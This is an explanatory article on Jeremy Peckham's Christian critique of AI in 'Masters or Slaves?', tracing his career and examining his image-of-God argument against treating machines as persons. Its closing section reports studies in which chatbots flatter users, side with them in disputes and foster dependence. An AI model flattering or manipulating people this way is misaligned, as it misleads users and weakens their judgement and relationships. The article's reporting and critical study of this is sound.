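# Jeremy Peckham's argument from the image of God against treating AI as human

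## Who is Jeremy Peckham, and what does the book argue?

Jeremy Peckham is a British technology entrepreneur and evangelical Christian who spent much of his career building computers that recognise speech. Evangelicals are Protestants who treat the Bible as the highest authority on belief and conduct, and who stress personal faith in Christ. Peckham's book *Masters or Slaves? AI and the Future of Humanity* (2021) is a Christian critique of artificial intelligence (AI). It starts from the biblical teaching that God made only human beings in his image and likeness. Theologians call this teaching *imago Dei*, Latin for "image of God". People show the image when they reason, make moral choices, work and love. Peckham worries that machines which imitate these abilities lead people to use their own less, and to treat the machines as persons. He concludes that people should limit which AI systems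 they build and how they use them.

### From speech recognition to a book about AI

Peckham began his career as a scientist at the Royal Aircraft Establishment, the British government's aviation research laboratory, where in 1980 he co-wrote a report on pilots' use of voice commands. He then moved to Logica, a British software company, and directed SUNDIAL (Speech Understanding and Dialogue), a five-year project that the European Community partly funded. In *Speech Understanding and Dialogue over the telephone* (1991), Peckham put the effort at 170 person-years, with partners in five countries.

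The project aimed to build a computer that anyone could phone to ask about flights or trains in ordinary sentences. Statistical models matched the caller's sounds to likely words, and a language module analysed their grammar and meaning. A dialogue manager selected the next question or answer, and a synthesiser spoke it. The designers wanted the system to handle hesitations, coughs and changes of subject. To learn what callers would need, they ran "Wizard of Oz" simulations, in which a person played the computer's part under set constraints. An early recogniser for Italian got about 76% of words right over the telephone, with a vocabulary of around 1,000 words. The project ended in August 1993 with prototypes in four languages, as Peckham (1993) reported in *A new generation of spoken dialogue systems*.

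Peckham therefore knows how much work it takes to make a machine converse. His vocabulary has since changed. In 1991 he wrote of "speech understanding" and an "intelligent co-operative dialogue system". In *Chat GPT* (2023), an article for the British evangelical network Affinity, he wrote that AI has "no intelligence at all" and complained about people who speak loosely of machines thinking. In a chapter of the book, republished by the Christian website Christ Over All (2024) as *An Excerpt from Jeremy Peckham's Masters or Slaves?*, he counts himself among the technologists who used to call technology neutral, and says he is "now much less convinced".

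Peckham's work on SUNDIAL equipped him to judge how people respond to talking machines, but it is a weaker guide to what the newest machines can do. SUNDIAL combined statistical speech recognition with explicit grammar rules, decades before today's chatbots, which run on large language models that learn to produce text from vast collections of writing.

In 1993 Peckham founded Vocalis through a management buy-out, in which managers buy the business they run. Vocalis had been Logica's voice systems division, and Tech Monitor described its early business as speech recognition for telephone directory networks. It floated on the London Stock Exchange in July 1996 and was worth £760 million at its peak. It collapsed in August 2003, by which time Paul Wright was chief executive (Cope, 2003, *Vocalis goes under with £1.5m debts*). Peckham went on to invest in other technology companies and sit on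 their boards.

Peckham came to theology as a layman. According to *Jeremy Peckham*, FOCLOnline's speaker biography, he served as a deacon and then for many years as an elder, a senior lay leader, at Eden Baptist Church in Cambridge. In 2009 he founded Africa Rural Trainers, which teaches the Bible to pastors in rural Kenya.

The book takes its title from a talk, *Masters or Slaves: AI and the Future of Civilisation*, which Peckham gave on 20 May 2019 at the European Leadership Forum, an annual meeting of evangelical leaders. He discussed AI in medicine, finance, justice, family care, transport and security, as well as its use by the state, and finished with a Christian response. At the same event he answered a question about whether the Christian view of humanity challenges the idea of an AI singularity, the supposed point at which machine intelligence would rapidly surpass human intelligence.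 Inter-Varsity Press published the book on 21 January 2021, with "Civilisation" in the subtitle changed to "Humanity".

### What the book covers

The book came out twenty-two months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The publisher's description lists face recognition that unlocks a phone or lets the state track its citizens, software that makes decisions from personal data, and chatbots that run people's digital errands as examples of AI. It describes the self-driving car as "just around the corner". One of Peckham's examples in the republished chapter is Google Duplex, a project to let a digital assistant book a restaurant table by itself. Most of the systems he had in mind could each do only one kind of job.

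Eddy Wu, a doctoral student at an American Baptist seminary, reviewed the book chapter by chapter in *Perspectives on Science and Christian Faith* (2021). The book opens with a short story about the Jefferson family, who start their day in a house full of computers. A brief history of computing and AI follows, then a discussion of whether technology is neutral, and then the chapter on the image of God. Six chapters apply this idea to reasoning and decisions, relationships, freedom and privacy, moral responsibility, work, and the sense of what is real. The last two chapters give the Christian response and end with a set of propositions, described in booksellers' copy as a "Christian manifesto" for AI.

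Wu says Peckham's technical background sets the book apart from other Christian writing on AI, since many Christians who discuss the subject lack such training. Wu also wanted a fuller account of what AI is, and that gap matters later in the argument.

### The argument in six steps

The argument below is a reconstruction, since Peckham does not lay it out as numbered premises. The reconstruction draws on the parts of the book he has republished or adapted, his articles, and Wu's review.

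1. Human beings, alone in creation, bear God's image.
2. They express the image in abilities such as reasoning and moral choice, in responsibility for the rest of creation, and in love for God and for one another.
3. AI systems simulate these human traits, and so invite people to rely on the systems and to treat them as persons.
4. Reliance weakens people's use of their own abilities and relationships, and treating machines as persons blurs the line between people and machines.
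5. To diminish image-bearing, which is the way people reflect God's character in how they live, is an affront to God.
6. People therefore need to limit how they make and use AI.

Peckham sets out his claims about what human beings are in *Made in His image* (2023), an article he adapted in part from pages 43 to 65 of the book. He combines three older accounts of the image of God, which place it in human attributes, in a human task and in human relationships. Wu found the same starting point in the book, that the image separates people from everything else, living or not, and includes real freedom of choice. Peckham thinks AI can make people live out the image less well, but he does not think a machine can remove it. He holds that it survived even the fall, the first human disobedience in Genesis.

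Peckham makes the claim about reliance most plainly in *The ethical implications of 4IR*, a journal paper he wrote within months of the book. ("4IR" is the "Fourth Industrial Revolution", a label for AI and the technologies arriving with it.) He argues that as machines simulate more human capabilities, people come to rely on them and "dumb down our true humanity". In his view, they lose some of their capacity for empathy, their judgement dulls as they hand over decisions, and with a self-driving car they hand over moral choice itself. Peckham repeated the passage almost word for word in the 2023 article on ChatGPT. The new chatbots were a far better example of a machine that simulates human abilities, but he had made the argument before they existed. The book also covers the treatment of machines as persons. According to Wu, in a chapter on chatbots and digital assistants, Peckham fears that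 people will form misplaced emotional attachments to these devices and even come under the illusion that they owe them ethical treatment.

The word "affront" comes from the 2023 article on the image of God, where Peckham writes that whenever people's mirroring of God's image is diminished, "it's an affront to God". A 2024 interview about the book, also titled *Masters or Slaves*, includes a segment with the blunter heading "Diminishing the Image of God is a Sin". Peckham is here moving from a harm to a wrong against God, and a reader without his faith has no reason to accept that step.

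Such a reader could still accept much of the rest. In the journal paper, which he wrote for people interested in business ethics, Peckham gives the image of God one paragraph and otherwise speaks of "humanness". He lists much the same harms and asks readers to act if they want to preserve what is unique about being human. That "if" makes the paper's case weaker, because someone who would happily give up some skill at reasoning for convenience can treat the loss as a drawback to weigh. As an evangelical, Peckham thinks the choice is not wholly theirs to make.

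Peckham offers a procedure for setting limits on AI more than a list of bans. The journal paper reproduces the book's framework, which involves working out how an application affects the people who use it or are subject to it, then asking what a virtuous response would be. That response may be to modify the system, avoid it, set standards or regulate. His virtues are Plato's four (wisdom, justice, self-control and courage) and love, which Christians added.

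Peckham tries the method on predictive policing, in which software directs police towards likely offenders. He weighs safer streets against wrongful arrests and lost privacy, and decides that justice and wisdom count against the technology. He accepts that a society that rejects it may suffer more crime or terrorism, and calls that "a balancing price to pay". The procedure leaves much to judgement, since somebody with the same virtues but a greater fear of terrorism could reach the opposite conclusion.

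Other uses trouble him little. In *Imitating Christ in an Age of AI*, a 2024 essay for Christ Over All, he sees no harm in face recognition that unlocks a phone, and he welcomes surgical robots, mine clearance and the search for new drugs. His rule of thumb is that AI should extend what people can do, not replace them. In *Children and AI* (2026) he writes that he is "certainly not advocating that we give up technology". He wants people to become its masters, using it deliberately and for chosen purposes.

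### A different worry from loss of control

The slaves in Peckham's *Masters or Slaves?* are people who cannot put the phone down, held by habit and by the companies that profit from it. The machine needs no plans of its own. This differs from a fear often raised in the debate about AI safety, loss of control, in which an advanced AI system pursues goals that its makers did not intend and people can no longer stop it. At the extreme, loss of control is an existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or to its whole future. In the 2023 article on ChatGPT, Peckham wrote that the danger lies less in any intelligence these systems have than in people's belief that they have it. On this account, even quite a stupid machine can do the damage if people take it for a companion or an authority.

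Peckham is impatient with warnings that AI threatens human existence. Booksellers' copy for the book refers to the "scaremongering of popular authors who suggest AI will soon surpass human intelligence", though that may be the publisher's wording. In the 2024 essay, Peckham found it ironic that the leaders of AI companies were warning of existential risk from the technology they sell. He credited their "agenda setting" with the first global summit on AI safety, which Britain hosted in November 2023, and with the safety institutes that the British and American governments then set up. He complained that these institutes focus more on "imagined future risks" than on how AI applications are shaping people now, and that they were neglecting the concerns minority groups had raised about biased data, privacy and unjust automated decisions.

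Peckham's complaint about attention has some merit, but he gives little support for it, and the essay doesn't survey what the institutes were working on. His charge of agenda-setting concerns the motives of the people giving the warning, and a company can have selfish reasons for pointing to a real danger. Peckham does not believe that AI will ever have "true human attributes such as intelligence, free thinking and consciousness", but a system without free thought or consciousness in his sense could still do serious harm before anyone managed to stop it.

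Peckham's argument does not depend on the dismissal. Someone could accept all six steps and still fear loss of control, since the two worries are compatible even though they compete for money and political attention.

Since the book, Peckham has publicly made the case for focusing on AI's present harms as a member of the AI, Faith and Civil Society Commission. The Commission began with a meeting of 30 leaders from religious and civil society groups shortly before the 2023 summit. According to their letter, posted by the Christian think tank Theos, the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace and the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life supported the effort, and Google hosted it. The Commission formally opened in London that December. "We need to change the narrative," Peckham said at the launch, according to *Faith initiative backed by Abu Dhabi peace forum* (Shehadi, 2023). The backers wanted to stop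 large technology companies from steering the conversation towards existential risk while "racing ahead" with the technology. The members do not share a theology. They include Harris Bor, a rabbi, and Kate Devlin of Humanists UK, whose concerns about biased AI's effect on jobs and the treatment of low-paid content moderators do not rest on Genesis.

*AI & Faith Presentation by Jeremy Peckham 29 April* (Religious Freedom & Business Foundation, 2025) still listed him as a commissioner. That October he told a Christian news service that AI's overall impact was often overstated and that he hoped the "bubble may burst" (Mena, *Church of England calls for national conversation on AI*). By June 2026 he was describing a "craze for AI" that had spread through schools, workplaces, homes and even some churches.

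## What does Peckham mean by the image of God, and what is the biblical basis?

Peckham bases his doctrine on Genesis 1:26, where God says, "Let us make man in our image, after our likeness", and gives human beings dominion over the fish, the birds, the livestock and all the earth. In his 2023 article on the image of God, Peckham observes that the Bible describes nothing else in creation as made in God's image. The article came out a year after ChatGPT and adds remarks about chatbots to what he wrote in the book.

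Peckham is right about the wording, but a verse can reserve the image for human beings without explaining what it is. His explanation combines accounts based on attributes, task and relationships, with attributes as the foundation.

### Attributes that mirror God's

On the ontological view, people bear the image of God through attributes that resemble God's own. Peckham starts with God to identify these attributes. He argues that because God has no physical form, the likeness must lie in God's nature, which the rest of the Bible describes. God is good and truthful, and God reasons, works and creates. Human beings share these attributes, though imperfectly. Peckham leaves out attributes that people lack, such as being eternal and present everywhere.

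Freedom and reason matter most to Peckham's argument. His biblical basis for freedom is the Garden of Eden, where Adam and Eve could obey or disobey God's command about the tree of the knowledge of good and evil. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has written that free will exists only in stories people have invented. Peckham answers that moral responsibility depends on free will, but this is a reason to hope that free will exists, not evidence that it does. Wu noted that the book does not work through the philosophical positions on free will.

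To support including reason in the image of God, Peckham quotes Isaiah 1:18: "Come now, let us reason together, says the Lord". God treats a people who have gone astray as able to follow an argument and change their ways. Peckham also mentions Adam's naming of the animals, and adds that animals show nothing like human reasoning. His list also includes truth, meaning agreement with fact. In 2023 he applied this to ChatGPT, whose answers blend many texts and cannot be traced to any one speaker. He thought Christians, whom the Bible calls to speak truthfully, should be wary of it.

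Peckham cites two early theologians in support. He says that Tertullian, who wrote in North Africa around the year 200, saw free will as the essential mark of the image, and that Augustine, two centuries later, found it in memory, intelligence and will. Both held more complicated views. According to Søes's encyclopaedia article *Image of God (Imago Dei)*, Tertullian thought that people correspond to God in freedom and goodness, but he called reason and will "signs" of the image, which was itself a person's relation to God. For Augustine, memory, intellect and will together mirror the Trinity, the one God who Christians believe is Father, Son and Holy Spirit. They matter because through them a person can come to know God. Both men linked the image with the mind and the will, but neither treated it as a set of abilities that would be just as valuable without God.

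The biblical argument also has a gap, because Isaiah 1:18 does not mention the image. Peckham has to infer that reasoning belongs to the image because God and people both reason, and he offers no rule for deciding which resemblances count. The Old Testament scholar J. Richard Middleton, whose book *The Liberating Image* (2005) Peckham cites, had already objected to this way of reading Genesis in an earlier essay, *The Liberating Image?* (1994). He complained that most interpreters have asked "not an exegetical, but a speculative, question" about how humans are like God and unlike animals, and have then read their own period's idea of humanity into the text.

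### A task from God

In Peckham's functional view, people are God's representatives. Another possible translation of Genesis 1:26, "let us make humanity as our image", supports this view, since it would mean that people serve as the image rather than have it. The verse then gives humanity dominion, and Peckham describes humanity as God's vicegerent, a deputy who governs on a ruler's behalf. Ancient kings put up statues to remind their subjects who was in charge. In Egypt and Mesopotamia, people regarded kings as sons of gods and therefore as the gods' images. The role involves labour and care as well as authority, since in Genesis 2:15 God puts the man in the garden "to work it and keep it". This happens before the fall, so Peckham regards work as part of God's design and not a punishment.

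Middleton, who makes a much fuller case, concludes that the image is a royal office that God has given to human beings as his agents on earth. The Hebrew word for image, *tselem*, can also mean an idol, which ancient worshippers took to be a visible, local representation of a god. Genesis 1 connects the image with ruling in two verses. It also portrays God as a king who creates by decree and announces his plan to a heavenly court. Surviving texts call a number of Egyptian pharaohs and about half a dozen Mesopotamian kings the image of a god.

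He thinks Genesis reached its present form in the sixth century BC, when many people from Judah were in exile in Babylon. In the *Enuma Elish*, a Babylonian creation story popular at the time, a god makes humans to do the lesser gods' menial work, using the blood of an executed rebel god. The exiles would have learned from Genesis 1 that everybody, including them, held a rank that the Babylonians reserved for their king.

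The Hebrew preposition translated "as" in "as our image" can also mean "according to", and Søes holds that grammar alone cannot decide between them. David Clines defended "as" in *The Image of God in Man* (1968), arguing that God has no image of his own for people to copy. Søes prefers "according to" and holds that God already had an image, that humans share in it, and that their rule over the earth is a consequence.

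Søes also doubts that an Israelite author would have presented people as statues of God, given the Old Testament's ban on images in worship. He notes that *demut*, the word for "likeness", never refers to a cult statue elsewhere in the Old Testament. Middleton cites a counterexample from outside the Bible, a ninth-century BC statue that archaeologists dug up in Syria in 1979. Its inscription refers to the statue using close relatives of both Hebrew words, *tselem* and *demut*. This makes Middleton's reading possible, but it cannot show what the Genesis writer meant. In *The Significance of God's Image in Man* (1991), Gerald Bray reported broad agreement that *tselem* refers mainly to a concrete shape and *demut* to a more abstract resemblance. *Demut* gives some support to Peckham's talk of likeness, but it does not specify what the likeness is.

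### Love of God and neighbour

Supporters of the relational view often start from the plural in "Let us make man in our image", which they take as a sign of relationship within God that human relationships reflect. Peckham admits that scholars dispute who "us" refers to, but he has no doubt that Father, Son and Holy Spirit all took part in creation. He also cites the making of the first woman as a companion for Adam, and Mark 12:30–31, where Jesus says the two most important commandments are to love God with all your heart, soul, mind and strength, and to love your neighbour as yourself. Peckham adds that love must be freely given to be love, so his relational view depends on the moral freedom in his ontological one.

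The plural in Genesis 1:26 is weak support for a relational reading of the image. On Middleton's reading, God is talking to the heavenly court, as in Isaiah 6:8, where he asks, "Who will go for us?" The Swiss theologian Karl Barth relied on the next verse, which at least mentions a human relationship alongside the image. He read its words "male and female he created them" as an explanation of the image. Mark 12 does not mention the image, and Christians can learn from its commandments what people are for, whatever "image" means.

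### Complement or rival

Peckham combines the ontological and functional views of the image because he thinks each depends on the other. A statue should look like the person it represents, and a deputy should act in keeping with the ruler's character. To represent God, people therefore need to share some of his attributes, and their task obliges them to display them. One of these attributes is love, which requires other people. Peckham knows that the functional view arose as a challenge to the ontological one, but he thinks it "would be a mistake" to treat it as an alternative meaning.

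Middleton proposes it as exactly that. *In Whose Image*, a 2006 review of his book in Christianity Today, credits him with showing the "futility" of looking for the part of a human being that best reflects God. Ryan Peterson, who has also written a book on the subject, says theologians have long disagreed with Old Testament scholars, with theologians preferring the soul, the mind or relationship and Old Testament scholars preferring kingly rule. Middleton wrote in 1994 of a "virtual consensus" among Old Testament scholars, though he acknowledged that they reach it in different ways and that some of their evidence is weaker than the rest.

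Middleton could agree with Peckham that governing the earth requires reason and choice, but treat them as qualifications for that role, as literacy is for a judge, rather than as the role itself. Middleton (2014), in *Further Thoughts on the Imago Dei*, writes that people show God's rule "through the range of their cultural activities", which presumably include designing machines. Someone who looks after a forest better by handing a calculation to software may therefore be living out the image rather well. Peckham could object if relying on software made people worse stewards, but he would have to show that it did. He needs the ontological view to claim that giving up reasoning is a loss in itself.

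Søes's reading partly supports Peckham, because it grounds dominion in something more basic. But that basis is a share in God's presence, whereas Peckham's argument needs it to be a set of abilities.

### What changed at the fall

Christians have long argued over what happened to the image at the fall, when Adam and Eve disobeyed God. Peckham uses a distinction from the Reformed tradition, the branch of Protestantism associated with John Calvin. In the narrow sense, the image consists of holiness, righteousness and knowledge of the truth, which humanity lost at the fall and can recover only through Christ. In the broad sense, it includes intelligence, natural affection and freedom to choose, which all human beings keep, although sin has made them worse at reasoning and loving.

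The distinction avoids a difficulty in the teaching of Martin Luther, who held that sin had destroyed the image completely. Louis Berkhof, the Reformed theologian whom Peckham cites, asked how people could lose the image and still be human if the image is what makes them human. Genesis 9:6 is also a problem for Luther, because there God condemns the shedding of human blood, after the flood, on the grounds that he made man in his own image. That would be a strange reason if nothing of the image remained. James 3:9 has a similar argument against cursing people, who are made in God's likeness.

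Colossians 3:10 speaks of a new self that is being renewed after the image of its creator, and Peckham takes this to mean that Christ begins to restore a damaged image. The theologian John Kilner denies that the image was ever damaged. According to the Center for Barth Studies' review of *Dignity and Destiny*, he finds no basis in scripture for the belief that it can be damaged or lost. Genesis 9:6 fits Kilner's view at least as well as Peckham's, and Colossians may mean that people change to match an image that stays the same. Peckham could easily accept this reading, since he also speaks of image-bearing, which can get better or worse while the image remains intact. But when he writes that redemption begins to restore the image, he fails to distinguish the image from image-bearing.

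### A term the Bible never defines

In *Children and AI*, Peckham concedes that the image is "nowhere defined in the Bible". Middleton counts only three passages about it in the Old Testament, all in the first nine chapters of Genesis, and only two in the New Testament that speak of people as created in God's image. Elsewhere the New Testament writers mostly use the word "image" for Christ, or for believers who are becoming like him.

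Peckham has recently put more emphasis on these later passages. In the 2026 article he cites Hebrews 1:3, which describes Christ as the exact representation of God. In *Living virtuously with AI chatbots*, Peckham (2025) calls his combination of the three views "consistent with a Christological perspective", meaning one that starts from Christ, and he links the likeness in Genesis with God's "moral qualities".

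The few biblical texts about the image of God support the belief that human beings have a special standing before God, which survived the fall and makes killing them a grave wrong. In the New Testament passages, people can also come to resemble God more closely in how they behave, and Colossians 3 goes on to list compassion, kindness and forgiveness. No passage identifies the image with intelligence or free choice, so Peckham relies on inference and tradition to include them.

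Peckham's argument would have stronger biblical support if it rested on character alone. He could then say that a machine that encourages laziness or dishonesty makes people less like God, and leave open whether thinking for oneself is part of the image.

### Infants and people with dementia

A newborn baby cannot weigh reasons or make moral choices, and a person with advanced dementia may have lost most of the ability to do either. If the image of God consists of such attributes, then a clever adult seems to bear more of it than a baby, and dementia seems to take it away gradually. Christians commonly base human dignity, the worth a person has simply as a human being, on the image, so that worth would vary too. Søes raises this problem for the whole tradition that ties the image to human capacities. Some of its defenders reply that a person needs only some of the capacities, but then they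 have to explain how many are enough.

Peckham does not rank people this way. He holds that all humanity keeps the broad image, and in 2026 he wrote that children "reflect something of God's nature". But his list of attributes does not explain why a baby should count fully, so he needs to add something to it.

Peckham could reply by appealing to the soul. He places the image in "the inner self, the soul or consciousness", and if substance dualism, the traditional belief in a non-physical soul, is true, the soul might be whole even when the brain is too young or too damaged to reason. But he also describes the soul as the thing that is conscious and "enables me to know that I am me", and dementia can destroy that kind of self-knowledge. The reply works only if the soul is still there when its normal activity has stopped. In that case, the soul usually reasons, but reasoning isn't what makes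 it God's image.

Defining the image by relationship might help, depending on whether the person has to do the relating. *What does the rise of artificial intelligence tell us about being human?*, a column on the Christian blog Psephizo, asks where a relational image leaves people who struggle to form relationships. A test of the capacity to love can exclude people just as a test of reason does. Peckham would do better to start from God's love for the person, which he calls unconditional, since it requires nothing of a baby. Søes describes relational accounts that ground dignity in God's act, and reports the complaint that they assert this dignity without evidence. Peckham's fellow believers may not mind, but other readers will want a further reason.

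Peckham's best answer is Genesis 9:6, which forbids killing human beings, whatever their intelligence, because God made them in his image. It protects a baby or a dementia patient as fully as anyone else. But the verse also limits his argument, because if someone who cannot reason has the full image, then the image does not consist in reasoning. He can still say that people express the image when they reason and that AI may weaken that expression, but not that people who reason less are any less in God's image.

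A version of the same objection applies to Middleton's reading, since a baby cannot govern anything. The objection is easier to answer here, because a person can hold an office before being able to carry out its duties, as a child who inherits a throne does.

Xu (2026), in *The Imago Dei*, looks for what underlies views of the image based on attributes, function, relationship and humanity's future in Christ. Xu argues that none of these views fully accounts for the whole person, who has a body as well as a soul and lives among other people. Xu proposes that the image marks human beings out for a history with God and for moral action towards others, and also moves them from within to take part in both. Xu holds that atheists take part in their own way, and that impaired or immature reason does not rule out a person's "potential for living towards God".

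Peckham also calls his view holistic, but he builds it by combining the older accounts, with attributes at the base. Xu's version depends less on what a person can currently do. Xu still has to explain what "potential" means for someone in the last stage of dementia, who will not recover. A Christian can point to the resurrection of the dead, but for anyone else "potential" adds little to the fact that the patient is human.

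Xu also draws a more hopeful conclusion about machines from the same doctrine, and thinks AI designed around empathy could extend what people do for one another without replacing them.

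## How is AI supposed to diminish people who bear God's image?

Peckham expects machines designed around empathy to hinder people from caring for one another, while Xu hopes they could help. Peckham thinks a machine that seems to care draws people in, and that they come to depend on it and get worse at the things it does for them. He also thinks they hand it responsibilities that only a person can hold, and may end up valuing the ease it brings above God.

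### Why the tool matters as well as the user

The National Rifle Association's slogan, "Guns don't kill people, people kill people", implies that technology is neutral and only its use is good or bad. Peckham (2024), in *Is ChatGPT really your friend?*, finds the same view among Christians and technology developers. In the book, Peckham replies that a gun makes killing much easier and so gives a would-be killer more options. A gun could be an effective doorstop, he says, but its makers designed it to take life.

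His other example is the clock. Monks kept their hours of worship by ringing bells and, from the early fourteenth century, by using mechanical clocks. Timekeeping later changed economies, and Peckham follows the historian David Landes in linking the clock to a civilisation that cares about productivity. In 2024 he contrasted Western cultures that live by the clock with African ones that value relationships and events more than units of time. He has worked in both and sees advantages in each.

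Peckham gives two reasons why technology is not neutral in its effect. People design and sell it for purposes that carry their values, and they usually need a profit. Users are also fallible, so a product can hold their attention by playing on greed, vanity, lust, insecurity or anger. The gun illustrates the point about purpose. The clock shows that a tool can reshape a society in ways nobody planned, since the monks wanted to pray on time and didn't mean to change anyone else's working day. It illustrates neither of Peckham's reasons, but it helps his argument because he then doesn't have to prove bad motives in every case.

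The philosopher David Morrow, whom Peckham cites, describes two effects of technology that don't depend on bad motives either. It can tempt people to take a small reward now over a larger one later, as when someone goes online for an hour instead of practising an instrument as they had planned. It can also worsen a shared problem, as factory ships do by making overfishing far easier than it was with fishing rods. The political theorist Langdon Winner made a related point in 1986, that people can switch off their own televisions but still live among others whose conversation revolves around TV. Someone who refuses to use a chatbot at work is in much the same position.

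Peckham objects mainly to designs that exploit a weakness. He also puts a great deal of weight on profit. Companies funded by advertising gain when people cannot stop using their digital assistants. But profit alone does not explain the harm, because toasters are also sold for profit and he concedes that a toaster hardly affects what it means to be human. Some of his objections have nothing to do with money, since he is just as wary of apps that Christians have built to write prayers.

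Some evangelicals would put it differently. Christ Over All's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* quotes with approval the Christian writer Jason Thacker, who calls technology "amoral" but accepts that people can design it for evil purposes. Peckham agrees that an artefact has no morals of its own, so they disagree less than the argument over the word "neutral" suggests. He goes further in holding that a tool made and used with good intentions can still form bad habits.

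### A companion chatbot, step by step

The book applies the argument to digital assistants such as Amazon's Alexa. A table in the book, which Peckham reprinted in 2024, lists the marks of a good relationship beside the ways such a device may affect its owner. The table fits companion chatbots even better. Peckham has since written about these programs, which play the part of a friend or romantic partner.

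Suppose a man who lives alone starts talking to a chatbot in the evenings. It answers in warm, fluent sentences, and he responds as he would to a friend, because other people are his only model for conversation. Peckham explains this with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the habit of making sense of a thing by treating it as a rational agent. The man can know that he is talking to software and still feel that it likes him. A boy at Reading School asked Peckham whether AI has a personality, "because it's always happy to see me".

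According to the table, people may prefer the device because it doesn't answer back, seems empathetic, is easier to deal with and does what they command. Few friends are as convenient, since they get tired and want to talk about their own day. In 2025 Peckham cited a report that personalised chatbots such as Character.AI's keep users engaged five times longer than ChatGPT does. Long sessions are weak evidence of dependence, though, because people also spend a long time on things they merely enjoy.

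Peckham expects the man to get out of practice at listening, commitment and putting others first. The table lists abrupt speech, poor attention, less reflection, a readiness to accept answers without question, and gender stereotyping as risks. In a review of the book, Wu noted Peckham's concern that designers often make these assistants female. A skill like listening could plausibly decline without practice. But the man might instead use the chatbot to rehearse a difficult conversation before having it, and the table has no column for gains like this.

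Next he asks the chatbot what to do about a quarrel with his sister, and does what it suggests. Peckham calls this giving an artefact "proxy agency". He is not quite consistent about it, since he wrote in 2023 that people in self-driving cars hand over their moral agency, and a year later that nobody can delegate it to an artefact. The sensible reading is that people can hand over a decision but remain responsible for it. He cites a case that a passenger won against a Canadian airline after its chatbot misstated its policy on bereavement travel. The judge held the company liable for the information on its website, whether or not a chatbot had produced it.

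Responsibility is harder to settle when an AI companion does the harm. Peckham describes the case of Sewell Setzer, a teenager who killed himself after interacting with a chatbot that imitated a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother sued Google and Character.AI, which argued that the chatbot's output was constitutionally protected speech, but the court allowed the case to proceed. Peckham thinks companies would release far fewer such systems if the law made them explicitly liable.

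The last harm Peckham describes is idolatry. He defines an idol as "anything that we value more than God". By that definition, the man makes the chatbot an idol if he stops going to church or seeing his sister because it is less trouble. Peckham also calls digital technology a "digital priesthood", since people increasingly deal with one another and with the world through it. The phrase is harsh coming from a Protestant, whose tradition teaches that believers need no human priest to reach God.

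For Peckham, a bad habit becomes a sin when it is idolatrous. His example of idolatry is a Christian who has an app write a prayer, and he asks whether this person values convenience above being a faithful witness. One lazy prayer is weak evidence of what someone values most. Christians have also long prayed in words that other people wrote. Peckham could answer that a human author meant those words, but he would then be objecting to the lack of a human author rather than to convenience.

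### The six areas

Peckham thinks AI can diminish people in six areas, including relationships. His October 2025 list covers the same six areas as the chapters in his 2021 book, in a different order.

| Area in 2025 | Chapter in 2021 | A use that worries Peckham |
|---|---|---|
| Cognition and creativity | Mind over matter | A pastor has a chatbot write the sermon |
| Embodied relationships | Love or Deepfake? | A companion chatbot replaces friends |
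| Freedom and privacy | Convenience or freedom? | The state tracks people by their faces |
| Moral agency | Autonomy or responsibility? | Nobody answers for what an automated system does |
| Dignity of work | Leisure or dignity? | A company replaces its staff where it could have assisted them |
| Truth and reality | A mirror world or reality? | Fake videos and machine-written news spread |

The last area has changed most. In 2021 it concerned video games and virtual reality, and Wu found Peckham's chapter on them dated, partly because it overlooked the communities that players form. By 2025 Peckham was writing about invented legal references and more than 1,200 AI-generated news sites. These newer examples suit his argument better, since players usually know that a game isn't real.

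Peckham insists that AI "isn't coming for your job". He says chief executives and politicians decide whether to replace workers with AI, and he asks why they would rather replace people than help them.

### What can AI erode if everyone keeps the image?

Peckham sometimes writes as though technology could damage the image itself, as when he worries in the book about what gadgets may be doing "to the image of God in us". But he also relies on Genesis 9:6 to show that the image survived the fall, and if the fall could not destroy it, AI is very unlikely to do so.

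Separating a person's worth from how that person lives resolves the contradiction. On this view, worth comes with being made in God's image, and no machine can lower it. The man with the companion chatbot is worth as much as he was before he downloaded it, and killing him would be just as wrong. But he may have become less patient or less willing to be interrupted, and so reflect God's character less well. Reflecting God's character is image-bearing, which Peckham says the use of AI might tarnish.

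AI can also change how other people treat someone. In his Christ Over All essay, Peckham objects to mass surveillance because it infringes freedom, privacy and autonomy, which he counts as part of being made in God's likeness. But a woman whom the state tracks through the streets may be as kind and truthful as ever. She bears the image no worse than before, even though the state has failed to treat her as her worth requires.

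Peckham uses "diminish" in both cases, though they call for different remedies. The man might recover by changing his habits, but the woman cannot escape the cameras by changing hers and needs a law or a court to protect her.

### Evidence on flattery, loneliness and learning

In 2026 Peckham supported his claims about relationships with two studies. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, examined sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily. They selected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, using only posts where the top comment said the writer had. On average, the 11 models they tested cleared the writer in 51% of cases.

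They then ran two randomised experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a written dispute and read an AI reply that either took their side or said they were in the wrong. In the other, 800 people talked to a chatbot for eight rounds about a real conflict from their past. Those who got the flattering replies thought themselves more in the right, by 2.04 points on a seven-point scale for the written disputes and 1.04 for the live chats. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends, by 1.45 and 0.49 points respectively. They trusted the flattering AI more and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher.

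People were randomly assigned to the replies they got, so the replies caused the difference, but it is less clear how much of it was due to flattery. In the live study, Cheng and colleagues had instructed the comparison chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some people may have become readier to apologise because its replies were harsh, and the study didn't include a group that talked to a neutral adviser or a group that talked to nobody. Straight after the chat, the researchers recorded what people intended to do, but they didn't track whether people later made up with anyone.

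One of their results fits poorly with Peckham's emphasis on human likeness. For the written disputes, the researchers gave some replies the tone of a close friend and others a more machine-like tone. The tone made no difference to how people judged the dispute. Being told they were right swayed them, and a machine can tell them that without seeming like a friend.

Peckham argues that the design of chatbots can make people addicted, and he quotes a finding from *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) that heavier daily use went with more loneliness and dependence and less socialising. The researchers followed 981 people for four weeks and more than 300,000 messages, randomly assigning them to text or voice chatbots and to different kinds of conversation. They did not assign how much each person used the chatbot, so the finding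 is only a correlation, and lonely people may chat more.

In their revised abstract, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects from the differences they did assign. Every group had a chatbot, so the trial could not show whether having one is worse than having none. Peckham may still be right about loneliness, but this study is poor support for a causal claim.

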